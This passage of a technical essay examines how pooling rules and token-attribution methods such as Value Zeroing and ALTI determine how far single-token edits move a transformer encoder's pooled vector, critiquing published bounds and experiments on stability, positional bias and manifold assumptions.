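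When sets can differ in size, each rule is Lipschitz for only one of the three distances. The mean, for example, is not Lipschitz for the Hausdorff distance. The sets {0, 0, 1} and {0, 1, 1} contain the same two values, so the Hausdorff distance between them is zero, but their means are 1/3 and 2/3. Whether one rule is more stable than another therefore depends on how we measure the change in the input.

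### The theorem in *Pool Me Wisely*

Ennadir and colleagues derive a bound for a whole encoder with each of the four pooling rules. They analyse one layer with $H$ attention heads and a feed-forward network with a single weight matrix. They assume bounded inputs and an activation function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which holds for ReLU but not quite for BERT's GELU. They also replace ordinary layer normalisation with a variant whose Lipschitz constant is at most $d/(d-1)$, or 1.001 for BERT-base.

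They call a network $f$ $(\epsilon, \sigma, \gamma)$-expressive if

$$P\big(\|f(\tilde{X}) - f(X)\| > \sigma\big) \le \gamma$$

for inputs $\tilde{X}$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $X$. Their theorem gives

$$\gamma = \rho\, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^2 C_1 C_2$$

where only $\rho$ depends on the pooling rule. It is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the average, 1 for a single token such as CLS, $\sqrt{n}$ for the sum and $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ for the maximum. The other constants are

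$$C_1 = 1 + \|W^O\|\sqrt{H}\, \max_h \left[ \|W^V_h\| \left( \frac{4nB^2}{\sqrt{d/H}}\, \|W^Q_h\|\, \|W^K_h\| + 1 \right) \right], \qquad C_2 = 1 + \|W_{\mathrm{FFN}}\|$$

with $B$ the largest length of an input vector.

The proof first bounds the Lipschitz constant of the layer. Averaging multiplies the matrix of final vectors by a row of $n$ entries equal to $1/n$, which has length $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the sum, the row consists of ones and has length $\sqrt{n}$. For CLS, the row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is 1. Multiplying the row's length by the layer's constant gives a Lipschitz constant $K$ for the whole network, so the output moves by at most $K\epsilon$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $\sigma$ with probability at most its average divided by $\sigma$, which gives $\gamma = K\epsilon/\sigma$.

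The last step adds nothing to the Lipschitz bound, however. If $\gamma$ is below 1, then $K\epsilon$ is below $\sigma$, so the output cannot move by more than $\sigma$ and the probability is exactly zero. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the theorem places no limit on the probability.

The paper introduces expressivity as the ability to tell dissimilar inputs apart, but its formal definition limits how often a network separates similar ones. A network that gives the same vector for every input would satisfy the definition with $\gamma = 0$. The defined property is therefore stability, and a large $\gamma$ is a weak guarantee of it. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ for the sum means only that the proof doesn't rule out a large shift, which doesn't support the paper's suggestion that sum pooling captures fine detail.

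### What the factors leave out

The constant $C_1$ also contains $n$, so the bound for average pooling doesn't necessarily fall with length, despite the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$. The table gives $K$ for BERT-base's sizes, with all matrix norms set to 1 and $B = 27.7$.

| Rule | $\rho$ | $K$ for 128 tokens | $K$ for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| CLS | 1 | 340,000 | 1.4 million |
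| Sum | $\sqrt{n}$ | 3.9 million | 31 million |
| Max | $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ | 3.9 million | 31 million |

The bound for average pooling doubles when the input becomes four times as long. It is also far too large to be useful: for a word swap that moves the starting vector by 9, it allows the average to move by up to 270,000, when the possible maximum is 55.4. For several layers, the constants multiply, but $\rho$ should enter the product only once because pooling happens only once.

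The attention part of the proof has a gap. It bounds the effect of each input vector on each output vector and uses the largest of these bounds for the whole layer, although the separate effects can add up. The stated constant still seems safe at these sizes, because the bound that Castin and colleagues proved for a single head is much smaller, at 7,500 instead of 197,000 for 512 tokens. Their bound grows as $\sqrt{n}$, but averaging cancels this growth, so the bound for a single head followed by averaging is about 340 for 6 tokens and 330 for 512.

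The pooling rule with the smaller bound also need not have the smaller shift. Average pooling reaches its factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$ only when all the final vectors move equally in the same direction, and then the CLS vector moves exactly as far as the average. CLS pooling reaches its factor of 1 only when no other position moves. One edit can't meet both conditions, so the ratio of $\sqrt{n}$ between the bounds isn't the ratio between the two shifts it causes.

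The factor for the maximum depends on how we measure the change in a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm, the matrix's largest stretch factor, can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$. The proof first bounds the change in the maximum by the Frobenius norm of the change in the final vectors, which gives a factor of 1, the same as for CLS. It then converts to the spectral norm, which introduces the factor of $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$. The conversion looks unnecessary to me, because the derivatives in the attention part already measure change in the Frobenius norm. Editing one token changes only one row of the input matrix, so the two norms of that change are equal.

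The paper extends the theorem to L2 attention and cosine-similarity attention. Only $C_1$ changes, and the four pooling factors stay the same.

### Noise and replaced words

To test the theorem, Ennadir and colleagues added random noise of increasing size to the inputs of text, image and time-series models and measured the average distance between the pooled outputs. Even small noise moved the sum-pooled output a lot, while the average-pooled output stayed stable. This difference is arithmetic, since in any encoder the sum of $n$ token vectors moves exactly $n$ times as far as their average. The noise changed the whole input, so the test doesn't measure the effect of editing one token.

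In a second test, closer to a one-token edit, the researchers wrote four variants of a base sentence, two with replaced adjectives that kept the meaning similar and two with unrelated words. They conclude that rules with larger factors capture subtle variations better, but multiplying all distances by $n$ doesn't make the similar and dissimilar variants easier to tell apart. If a synonym moves the average by 0.1 and an unrelated word moves it by 0.3, then with 10 tokens they move the sum by 1 and 3, and the ratio is still 3. A fairer comparison would divide each rule's shifts by the typical distance between its pooled vectors for different sentences.

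### Why task scores don't measure sensitivity

Most of the paper's evidence is task scores. The researchers froze pretrained networks and trained a linear layer on the pooled vectors. The table shows three of the tasks. STS-B measures the rank correlation between similarity scores for sentence pairs and human ratings, Banking is a text classification task, and CUB-200 involves identifying the species of a bird in a photograph.

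| Rule | STS-B, BERT | Banking, BERT | CUB-200, ViT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.587 | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Average | 0.713 | 85.1% | 71.5% |
| Sum | 0.714 | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| Max | 0.695 | 80.8% | 56.8% |

No rule was best on all three tasks, which supports the paper's advice to choose the rule for the task. But the scores don't measure how far an edit moves the vectors. If we multiply every pooled vector by 100, every shift becomes 100 times as long, but dividing a linear classifier's weights by 100 keeps its predictions the same. Average and sum pooling differ by a factor of $n$ in the theorem, yet they are nearly tied on STS-B.

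The differences in their scores may come from training. All the rules used the same learning rate, and the paper suggests that the larger norm of summed vectors speeds up learning in some of its time-series tests. When inputs vary in length, the sum also carries information about input length that the average lacks.

Accuracy depends on whether the pooled vector contains the right information in a form the linear layer can use. A small shift may change the predicted class when a larger one in a different direction doesn't. Accuracy also depends on how the network was pretrained. BERT's CLS vector is a poor sentence representation before fine-tuning, while vision transformers commonly use theirs for classification. This could explain why CLS came last on the two text tasks and first on the bird task. The paper's explanation is that fine-grained image classification needs local information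 and text classification needs global context, but the scores fit both explanations.

An adversarial test put the pooling rules in almost the reverse of the theorem's order. Ennadir and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. With changes limited to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 29.4 per cent of the time with CLS pooling, 28.2 with average pooling, 26.0 with maximum pooling and 10.9 with sum pooling.

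I doubt that sum pooling is as robust as it looks. The attack's success rate against it was the same, 10.92 per cent, when the limit was only 3/255, and on the 100-class version of the dataset it rose only from 20.67 to 20.68 per cent. Longer pooled vectors can make a classifier so confident that its gradient is nearly zero, which leaves the attack no useful direction to follow. A different attack might succeed much more often.

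### Pooling with attention

A pooling rule can also learn to weight some positions more than others. If the weights $w_j$ are non-negative, sum to one and don't depend on the input, the direct term becomes $w_i\,\Delta h_i$. The factor $\rho$ becomes the Euclidean norm of the weight vector, which is $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the weights are equal and 1 when one position has all the weight. Ennadir and colleagues trained such weights for the language model Mistral-7B. The weights were nearly equal for text classification and concentrated on the last token for next-token prediction.

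Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, lets the pooling weights depend on the input. This method, adaptive pooling, adds an attention step after the encoder, with a single query computed from one of the final vectors. If the query matrix is zero, all the weights are equal and the result is ordinary averaging. CLS pooling is closely related because the encoder's last layer also computes a weighted average for a single query, that of the CLS token, and then applies a feed-forward step.

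Brothers divides the $n$ vectors into $k$ signal vectors, which affect the correct answer, and $n-k$ noise vectors, which don't. The signal loss is the mean squared distance between the pooled vector and the signal vectors. It is smallest when each signal vector has a weight of $1/k$ and each noise vector has a weight of zero. Averaging all $n$ vectors minimizes the loss only when there are no noise vectors or when the signal and noise vectors have the same mean.

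Softmax can approach the ideal weights if the signal logits are well above the noise logits. If the smallest gap between the two groups is $M$ and the noise logits span a range of $\epsilon_\eta$, the weight of a noise vector is at most

$$\frac{1}{k e^{M} + 1 + (n-k-1)\,e^{-\epsilon_\eta}}$$

If 4 of 128 vectors are signal and the rest are noise, averaging gives the noise 97 per cent of the weight. If all the noise logits are equal, adaptive pooling gives the noise at most 81 per cent when the gap between the signal and noise logits is 2, and at most 17 per cent when the gap is 5.

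This changes which edits matter. Replacing one noise token with another has little effect, but a signal token now has a weight near $1/k$ instead of $1/n$, so its direct term in the example is up to 32 times as large as under averaging. As in any attention head, a replacement with a high logit can take most of the weight, and an edit to the token that supplies the query can change all the weights.

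To test the method, Brothers generated a million sets of 128 points with 16 coordinates each. A 12-layer encoder predicted the centre of the $k$ points nearest to a marked target. The table shows the mean squared error for four values of $k$.

| Rule | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| Average | 0.093 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
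| CLS | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Adaptive | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

For $k = 1$ and $k = 4$, average pooling did no better than always predicting the centre of all 128 points, even with 12 layers before it. Max pooling results varied so much between training runs that their standard deviation exceeded their mean.

Unlike most task scores, this error relates to sensitivity, because we know how the correct answer responds to an edit. As long as the set of $k$ nearest points stays the same, moving one of them by $a$ moves the answer by $a/k$, and moving any other point doesn't change it. A network with a low error must roughly reproduce these responses. When $k = 1$, its output should move by $a$ if the nearest point does and stay the same if any other point moves, so low sensitivity to every token would be a fault.

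Adaptive pooling also lost the least reward in a simulated chase. Brothers trained an agent to catch three others and added obstacles that had no effect on the game. With the most obstacles, the reward fell by 77.4 per cent with average pooling, 70.4 with CLS, 60.7 with the maximum and 50.9 with adaptive pooling. However, adding obstacles isn't the same as editing one token, and the rewards measure how well an agent learned in a fixed training time, not how far the pooled representation moved.

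Adaptive pooling had only a small advantage on ordinary images. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 reached 84.5 per cent accuracy with CLS, 87.2 with the average and 88.0 with adaptive pooling, using a query averaged from the four central patches. On CIFAR-100, a query from the corner patch lowered accuracy from 61.2 to 57.1 per cent. CLS was clearly the worst rule here, but in Ennadir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with a pretrained ViT-small it performed about as well as the average, with 90.4 per cent against 90.1. This contrast is consistent with the idea that pretraining makes a CLS vector useful, though the networks also differed in other ways.

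### Averaging over many sentences

Long texts add another effect, because pooling blends sentences about different things. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, study the average of $k$ sentence vectors of length one. If $C_{\mathrm{pair}}$ is the mean cosine distance between two of the sentences and $C_{\mathrm{mean}}$ the mean cosine distance from a sentence to the average, then

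$$C_{\mathrm{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\mathrm{pair}}}$$

Ten sentences with a mean distance of 0.2 between them are on average 0.09 from their pooled vector, and this rises to 0.26 when the mean distance is 0.5. The square root in the formula is also the length of the average before rescaling, which falls from 0.91 to 0.74. Because the average is shorter in the more varied text, a shift of a given length at right angles to it changes its direction more. Mixing more topics therefore makes the average less similar to each sentence without making its direction harder to change.

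Real encoders process the whole text at once, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly. In one test, ten sentences from scientific abstracts were joined into one text and encoded with the model bge-large, and the result was compared with the vectors of the separate sentences. Across 600 such texts, the two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88.

A second theorem shows that averaging each of $N$ unit-length sentence vectors with $k$ others chosen at random lowers, on average, the mean pairwise distance between the vectors. Distance here is defined so that its mean is 1 minus the mean dot product. By the paper's formula, it falls by at most a fraction $1/N$, which is 1 per cent for 100 sentences and negligible for a large corpus. The paper nonetheless presents the theorem as proof that pooling makes representations collapse.

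The effect on cosine distance can be much larger, because averaging shortens the vectors. Suppose the sentences of a large corpus have an average cosine of 0.4, close to what bge-large gives for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. If we average the vectors of ten random sentences at a time, the mean dot product between these averages is still 0.4, but their squared length falls from 1 to about 0.46. Their average cosine therefore rises to 0.87, and the mean cosine distance drops from 0.6 to 0.13.

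To separate the effects of length and content, Gao, Xu and colleagues built texts of up to ten sentences by repeating one sentence, joining consecutive sentences, or joining random ones. On the abstracts, going from one sentence to ten reduced the mean pairwise distance about three times as much with random sentences as with repeated ones. They also searched for the nearest neighbours of 1,000 sentences. The top result almost always stayed the same with repetition, but with consecutive or random sentences it stayed the same in only about 70 per cent of searches, and less often as the texts grew.

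The experiments show that mixed content matters more than length, but they don't show that pooling causes the effect, because the researchers never compared pooling rules on the same encoder and attention also blends the sentences before pooling. Their argument for CLS pooling treats the CLS vector as a weighted average of token vectors, which leaves out the residual connections, the projections and the feed-forward networks.

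For one edit, it helps to compare the shift with the distance between unrelated texts. Suppose every text is the average of $k$ independent sentence vectors of length one, and two different sentences have an average cosine of $c$. Replacing one sentence then typically moves the pooled vector by $\sqrt{2(1-c)}/k$, while two unrelated texts are typically $\sqrt{2(1-c)/k}$ apart. The ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1-c)}\,/\,k}{\sqrt{2(1-c)/k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

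In a text of 100 sentences, replacing one moves the average by 1 per cent of the distance between two sentences. That is 10 per cent of the distance between two unrelated texts, because averaging brings unrelated texts closer together. If each text instead repeats one sentence 100 times, unrelated texts are as far apart as single sentences, so replacing one copy moves the average by only 1 per cent of the distance between texts.

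## Which tokens move the pooled vector most?

The token that gets the most attention from the CLS position does not necessarily move the CLS vector most. Blocking token $i$ moves a head's output by $\alpha_i(r - v_i)$, so the effect depends on the attention weight $\alpha_i$ and on how far the token's value $v_i$ is from $r$, the average of the other values. Suppose the CLS position gives the separator a weight of 0.5 and "hairy" a weight of 0.1. If the separator's value is 0.1 from its $r$ and the value of "hairy" is 2 from its own, blocking the separator moves the output by 0.05 and blocking "hairy" moves it by 0.2.

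The length of the value vector isn't enough to predict a token's influence either, because blocking a token with a short value vector can still move the output a long way. The methods Value Zeroing and ALTI combine attention weights with value vectors and then follow a token's influence through all the layers.

### Value Zeroing

Applied to the CLS position, Value Zeroing scores token $j$ by the cosine distance between a layer's usual output $x_1'$ and its output $x_1'^{(-j)}$ when the value of token $j$ is zero:

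$$C_{1j} = 1 - \cos\big(x_1',\; x_1'^{(-j)}\big)$$

Repeating this for every token and dividing each score by the total turns the scores into shares. Doing the same at every position gives a matrix of shares for the layer, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each input token's share in the final CLS vector.

For small shifts, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. If zeroing one token turns the output by 0.1 radians and zeroing another turns it by 0.2, their scores are 0.005 and 0.02, and their shares are 20 and 80 per cent. This ranks the tokens correctly but exaggerates the difference between them, and multiplying across layers uses the shares as well as the ranking. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, which proposed the method, found the same pattern with Euclidean distance in one of its tests.

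The paper tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which a single cue word determines the correct grammatical form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". A good measure should give the cue a large share in the vector at [MASK]. Value Zeroing gave cues a larger share in every layer of BERT than the other measures of mixing did, and raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

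In a second test, the researchers measured how easily a small classifier could read "singular" or "plural" from the [MASK] vector at each layer, and compared this with the share that each method assigned to the cue. The rank correlation was 0.65 for Value Zeroing in pretrained BERT and −0.96 for a method that multiplies gradients by inputs. The test favours any measure that rises with depth, because the classifier also performs better in deeper layers. All of these results concern the vector at [MASK], not the CLS vector.

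### ALTI

ALTI, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, credits a token according to how close its vector lies to the attention step's output. At position $t$ this output, $y_t$, is a sum of one vector $T_{tj}$ for each token plus a constant, and the token's share of the credit is

$$c_{tj} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \|y_t\|_1 - \|y_t - T_{tj}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \|y_t\|_1 - \|y_t - T_{tk}\|_1\big)}$$

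Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A token's contribution is zero if its vector is further from the output than the zero vector is.

Multiplying the matrices of all the layers then adds up the influence along every path. Take two layers and three tokens: CLS, "dog" and "hairy". Suppose that in the second layer the CLS position draws 0.5 of its vector from itself, 0.1 from the "dog" position and 0.4 from the "hairy" position. In the first layer, these three positions drew 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 of their vectors from "dog". The share of "dog" in the final CLS vector is then

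$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.38$$

More than half of this share arrives through the "hairy" position. The last layer alone would suggest that "dog" hardly matters.

ALTI's shares are never negative, so they can't represent two paths cancelling, which can happen in a real encoder. They also sum to one whether the tokens move the CLS vector a little or a lot, so they can rank tokens but can't predict the length of a shift. Value Zeroing has the same two limits, but it includes the feed-forward network, which ALTI leaves out.

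Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on the CLS vectors of fine-tuned sentiment classifiers. They deleted the top-ranked 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They then added up the four falls and divided by six, so the score can't exceed 0.67. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Ranking method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
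| Attention weights, multiplied across layers | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.083 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from an empty input to the real one. Across all models and datasets, ALTI scored 58 per cent higher on average. In another table, the paper gives ALTI's score on Yelp as 0.221, which is still well above the rest.

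Ferrando and colleagues also tested a version of their formula that replaced the distance with the length of $T_{tj}$ but still multiplied across layers. It scored 0.134 on SST-2, compared with 0.300 for a version of ALTI that kept the distance and measured it with Euclidean length. So although length was the better guide in the four-token example, distance to the output identified the important tokens much better in a trained classifier.

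These tests measure a class probability, so they can miss a token that moves the CLS vector in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Some of the deletions also remove half the input, a much larger change than editing one token.

### Where the two methods disagree

The four-token example shows how different the rankings can be. The table leaves out the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network.

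| Token | Shift when blocked | Value Zeroing share | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 57% | 0% |
| Second | 0.35 | 39% | 100% |
| Third | 0.30 | 3% | 0% |
| Fourth | 0.14 | 1% | 0% |

Value Zeroing ranks the tokens correctly but gives the third token a score near zero, because zeroing that token mostly lengthens the output, and cosine distance ignores length. The raw weights, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, also give the right order here, because all four value vectors have the same length.

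*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compared both methods on trained networks. The researchers blanked out each input token in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct word at [MASK] fell. They then computed the rank correlation between these drops and each method's scores.

| Method | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
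| Weight times length of the projected value | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing did best, but its rank correlation of 0.31 is weak. Editing each token in turn and measuring how far the pooled vector moves is a better way to find which token matters most in a particular sentence. This takes one run of the encoder per token.

ALTI's tests on CLS predate Value Zeroing, so they don't include it. ALTI's lower score at [MASK] doesn't show which method is better for CLS, because one edit can move different positions by very different amounts. For example, in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, changing "day at the park" to "walk at the beach" moved the CLS vector by only 2.2, compared with 17.8 and 15.8 for the replaced nouns. The shifts of all ten tokens add up to 73.6, so the average of the ten vectors moved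 by at most 7.4. These figures come from only one pair of sentences, measured four layers before the end.

The same paper claims that the tokens with the longest vectors account for 76 per cent of the movement, but it calculates this from made-up shifts. Even with real data, the calculation would show which vectors move, not which edits move the CLS vector.

### Separators, function words and content words

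Attention weights can be misleading, most clearly for separators. In BERT, separators have large attention weights but short value vectors, like the attention sinks that Mudarisov and colleagues measured in decoders. Deleting a separator may therefore have a large effect even though zeroing it changes little. It is uncertain how far deleting one moves an encoder's CLS vector.

Training greatly changes how much ordinary words move the pooled vector. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, measured each word's contribution to the pooled vector before and after contrastive training. They applied Integrated Gradients to every coordinate of the vector, using a sentence of padding tokens as the baseline, and combined the results into one weight per word. They scaled the weights to average 1 within each sentence.

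They compared these weights with a word's information gain, which measures how much the word reveals about the rest of its sentence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{u} P_{\mathrm{sent}}(u \mid w)\, \ln \frac{P_{\mathrm{sent}}(u \mid w)}{P(u)}$$

Here $P(u)$ is the overall frequency of word $u$, and $P_{\mathrm{sent}}(u \mid w)$ is its frequency in sentences that contain $w$. Nearly every kind of sentence contains "the", so its information gain is close to zero. "NLP" has a high information gain because it appears mostly among other technical words.

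The table shows the share of the variation in word weights that information gain explains, on 3,000 short sentences from STS-B.

| Starting model and pooling | Fine-tuned model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | Unsupervised SimCSE | 0.0% | 32.4% |
| RoBERTa, CLS | Unsupervised SimCSE | 2.0% | 29.7% |
| BERT, mean | SBERT | 24.4% | 22.9% |
| RoBERTa, mean | SRoBERTa | 4.2% | 31.4% |
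| MPNet, mean | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6% | 21.6% |

Before fine-tuning, a word's information gain was almost unrelated to its weight in BERT's CLS vector. After training with SimCSE, each extra unit of information gain raised the weight by 0.17. In sentences such as "a man is playing guitar.", training raised the weights of nouns like "guitar" and lowered those of "is" and the full stop.

SBERT is an exception because BERT with mean pooling already gave informative words more weight before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning doubled the slope but left the explained share about the same. Mean pooling alone doesn't explain the earlier weighting, since RoBERTa and MPNet showed almost none before fine-tuning when pooled the same way.

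Kurita and colleagues attribute the effect to contrastive training. To recognise a matching sentence, the encoder has to predict which words the match is likely to contain, and an informative word narrows this down the most. Their proof sketch ignores how a transformer changes each word's vector according to its context. The explanation is plausible, but even the best model leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained.

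The weights also don't measure the shift caused by a one-word edit, because they describe a path from padding to the full sentence, while the edit replaces one word and keeps the others. We expect replacing "guitar" to move a SimCSE vector further than replacing "is", particularly if the new word is equally informative and unrelated to "guitar". The size of the difference has to be measured directly.

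### Early and late positions

The start of a text seems to influence the pooled vector more than the rest. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text at the start, middle or end of documents and compared the pooled vectors before and after. They grouped the models by how each represents position. Some, like BERT, add a vector for each position. Rotary models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi models adjust each attention logit according to the distance between the two tokens.

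The table shows the average cosine after inserting text equal to 20 per cent of the document. The last two columns convert the cosine into the approximate distance between vectors of length one.

| Position method | Cosine, start | Cosine, end | Distance, start | Distance, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position vectors | 0.885 | 0.963 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Rotary | 0.819 | 0.968 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

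Lee and colleagues describe ALiBi models as the most robust, and the vectors of these models did move least. But the models also had the strongest bias in relative terms, because an insertion at the start moved their vectors about four times as far as one at the end. The exact values should be treated with some caution, because the paper's list of tested sizes doesn't include 20 per cent, and the gap of 15.4 per cent for rotary models exceeds the maximum of 12.3 per cent given in the abstract.

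Inserting text at the start also renumbers every token after it. In a model with position vectors, this changes the input vector of every original token, while an insertion at the end changes none of them. Renumbering can't be the whole explanation, because rotary and ALiBi models represent position only through the distances between tokens, and an insertion at the start doesn't change the distances between the original tokens.

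The researchers also cut the end off texts that were too long for the model. If a document already filled the model's input, text inserted at the end would be cut off, and text inserted at the start would push out some of the original. This would exaggerate the bias in long documents.

Removing text avoids the second problem in documents that fit. Removing the first half of the sentences lowered the median similarity 10.6 per cent more than removing the last half. Removing half of the sentences from the middle still left a median similarity of 0.95.

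The bias could come from the documents themselves, since important sentences often come first. To test this, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences and approximated each document's vector as a weighted sum of its sentences' vectors. The weights still tended to fall with position, with correlations between −0.08 and −0.13. A linear trend that weak explains less than 2 per cent of the variation in the weights, though it would understate a bias that affects only the first sentence.

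In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in many different orders, and compared the document's vector with each article's own vector. Whichever article came first was closest to the document's vector. Similarity usually fell most for the second and third articles, and sometimes recovered a little for later ones. In documents of mixed languages, English articles stayed well represented even in later positions.

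The bias appeared in mGTE, which uses the vector of a start token similar to CLS, and in jina-v3, which uses the mean of the token vectors. Mean pooling weights every final token vector equally, so in jina-v3 the bias must arise earlier, inside the encoder. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that the token vectors of later articles had moved further from their values when each article was encoded alone, while the first article kept most of its content.

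In mGTE, the start token attended more to the first 128 tokens than to any later block of that size. When the researchers equalized its total attention across blocks in the upper layers, without retraining, later articles became better represented. This result is stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone that attention contributes to the bias toward earlier text. The researchers still conclude that attention explains only part of the bias, because the attention pattern didn't always match the pattern of bias.

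*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports a similar bias in CLIP's text encoder, where tokens can attend only to earlier ones. The bias remained with rotary position embeddings and with average pooling, which also lowered performance by 1 or 2 per cent. The paper's remedy is to leave captions that summarise the image out of the training data.

Training is also the usual suspected cause of positional bias in text models. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists as possible causes contrastive training, articles that put the main point first, and truncating long texts at the end. Lee and colleagues favour truncation, since it means that a model sees early positions more often than late ones. They didn't train models with and without truncation, so this remains a hypothesis.

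All of these experiments move sentences or whole articles. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) come closer to single tokens in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* They hid the last pronoun in short biographies that contained two to six other words revealing the person's gender. In fine-tuned BERT, Value Zeroing gave the first of these words the largest share, while in GPT-2, a decoder, the last one counted most. The result for BERT held when they replaced the person's name with "he" or "she".

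They also replaced one cue's value with its value from a version of the text with the opposite gender, keeping the attention weights fixed. In a single head, this edit moves the output by $\alpha_i(v_i' - v_i)$, the value part of the replacement formula. This test identified the same cues. Again, they measured the vector and the prediction at [MASK]. The results make it likely that an early word can outweigh a later one with the same information, but not that it does so in a CLS vector.

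### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Deleting "not" from "the food was not good" reverses the meaning. But "not" is a common word, and common words tend to have a low information gain, so Kurita and colleagues' results suggest that a contrastively trained encoder will give it little weight. The vectors for the two versions of the sentence could then be closer together than those for "the food was not good" and "the music was not good". This is a prediction, since their experiments didn't single out negation.

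A sentiment classifier should be more sensitive to "not", since the word can change the correct label. In Ferrando and colleagues' examples from Yelp, the attribution method ALTI gave high scores to the words "not good" and "don't plan on returning" in reviews that BERT classified as negative. These are a few selected reviews, and the scores don't measure how far changing a word would move the pooled vector.

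The experiment by Marion and colleagues is a cleaner case, although it swaps adjectives instead of adding or removing a negation. One adjective, such as "nice" or "dirty", determines the label of each text. A linear classifier on the CLS vector of BERT without fine-tuning had an average accuracy across the twelve layers of 100 per cent on the 15,552 training texts, and 95 per cent on test texts that used the same adjectives but changed other words.

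Accuracy fell to between 64 and 75 per cent when the test used new adjectives, a new sentence pattern or both. The CLS vector therefore carries some general information about sentiment, but much of what the classifier learned was specific to the training texts. The perfect training score is also less impressive than the number of texts suggests, because the texts combine a limited set of words in fixed patterns.

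A correct classifier puts a lower limit on the shift. Let $w$ be its weight vector, and let $m$ and $m'$ be the distances of the CLS vector from the decision boundary before and after the swap. If the swap changes the predicted label, the vector has crossed the boundary, so

$$\|\Delta h_1\| \ge \frac{|w \cdot \Delta h_1|}{\|w\|} = m + m'$$

If the two vectors lie 0.05 from the boundary on opposite sides, a shift of 0.1 straight across it is enough to reverse the label. Replacing an animal's name in the same text could move the vector by 5 along the boundary without changing the label. Marion and colleagues report accuracies but not distances from the boundary, so we can't tell from their result how far the adjective moved the CLS vector.

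## Do representations lie on a smooth manifold, and does it matter?

Many arguments about small edits rely on a picture in which an encoder's vectors lie on a smooth, low-dimensional manifold, much as places on Earth lie on a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. In this picture, replacing a word with a synonym moves the vector a short way along the surface, and replacing it with a nonsensical word moves the vector off the surface. The picture combines four assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

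| Assumption | A conclusion that needs it |
|---|---|
| Token vectors lie on a low-dimensional smooth manifold | Near any word, replacements move the starting vector in only a few directions |
| Pooled vectors lie on one too | A short shift points almost entirely in a few directions |
| An edit that keeps the meaning is a short move along the manifold | Synonyms cause small shifts |
| A harmful or unnatural edit leaves the manifold | We can detect the edit by its distance from the manifold, or undo it by moving the vector back |

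The hull bound relies only on attention weights being non-negative and summing to one, so it would hold even if the value vectors were scattered at random.

The first two assumptions rule out little unless we also limit how sharply the manifold can bend. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, and a smooth curve with no limit on its curvature can pass through any 30,000 points.

Even if token vectors lie on a manifold, the pooled vectors may not lie on a low-dimensional one. If each word could move in 10 directions, a text of 128 words could move in 1,280, more than the 768 dimensions of the pooled vector. Pooled vectors can also lie on a manifold when token vectors don't. Two crossing lines aren't a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the crossing point looks like a single line, but the map $(x, y) \mapsto x + y$ sends them both to one line.

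### Averaging leaves a curved manifold

Attention and mean pooling both take averages, and the average of points on a curved manifold usually lies off it. For example, if two points on a circle of radius 1 are separated by an angle $\theta$, their midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of $1 - \cos(\theta/2)$ from it.

| Angle between the points | Distance between them | Distance of the midpoint from the circle |
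|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.134 |
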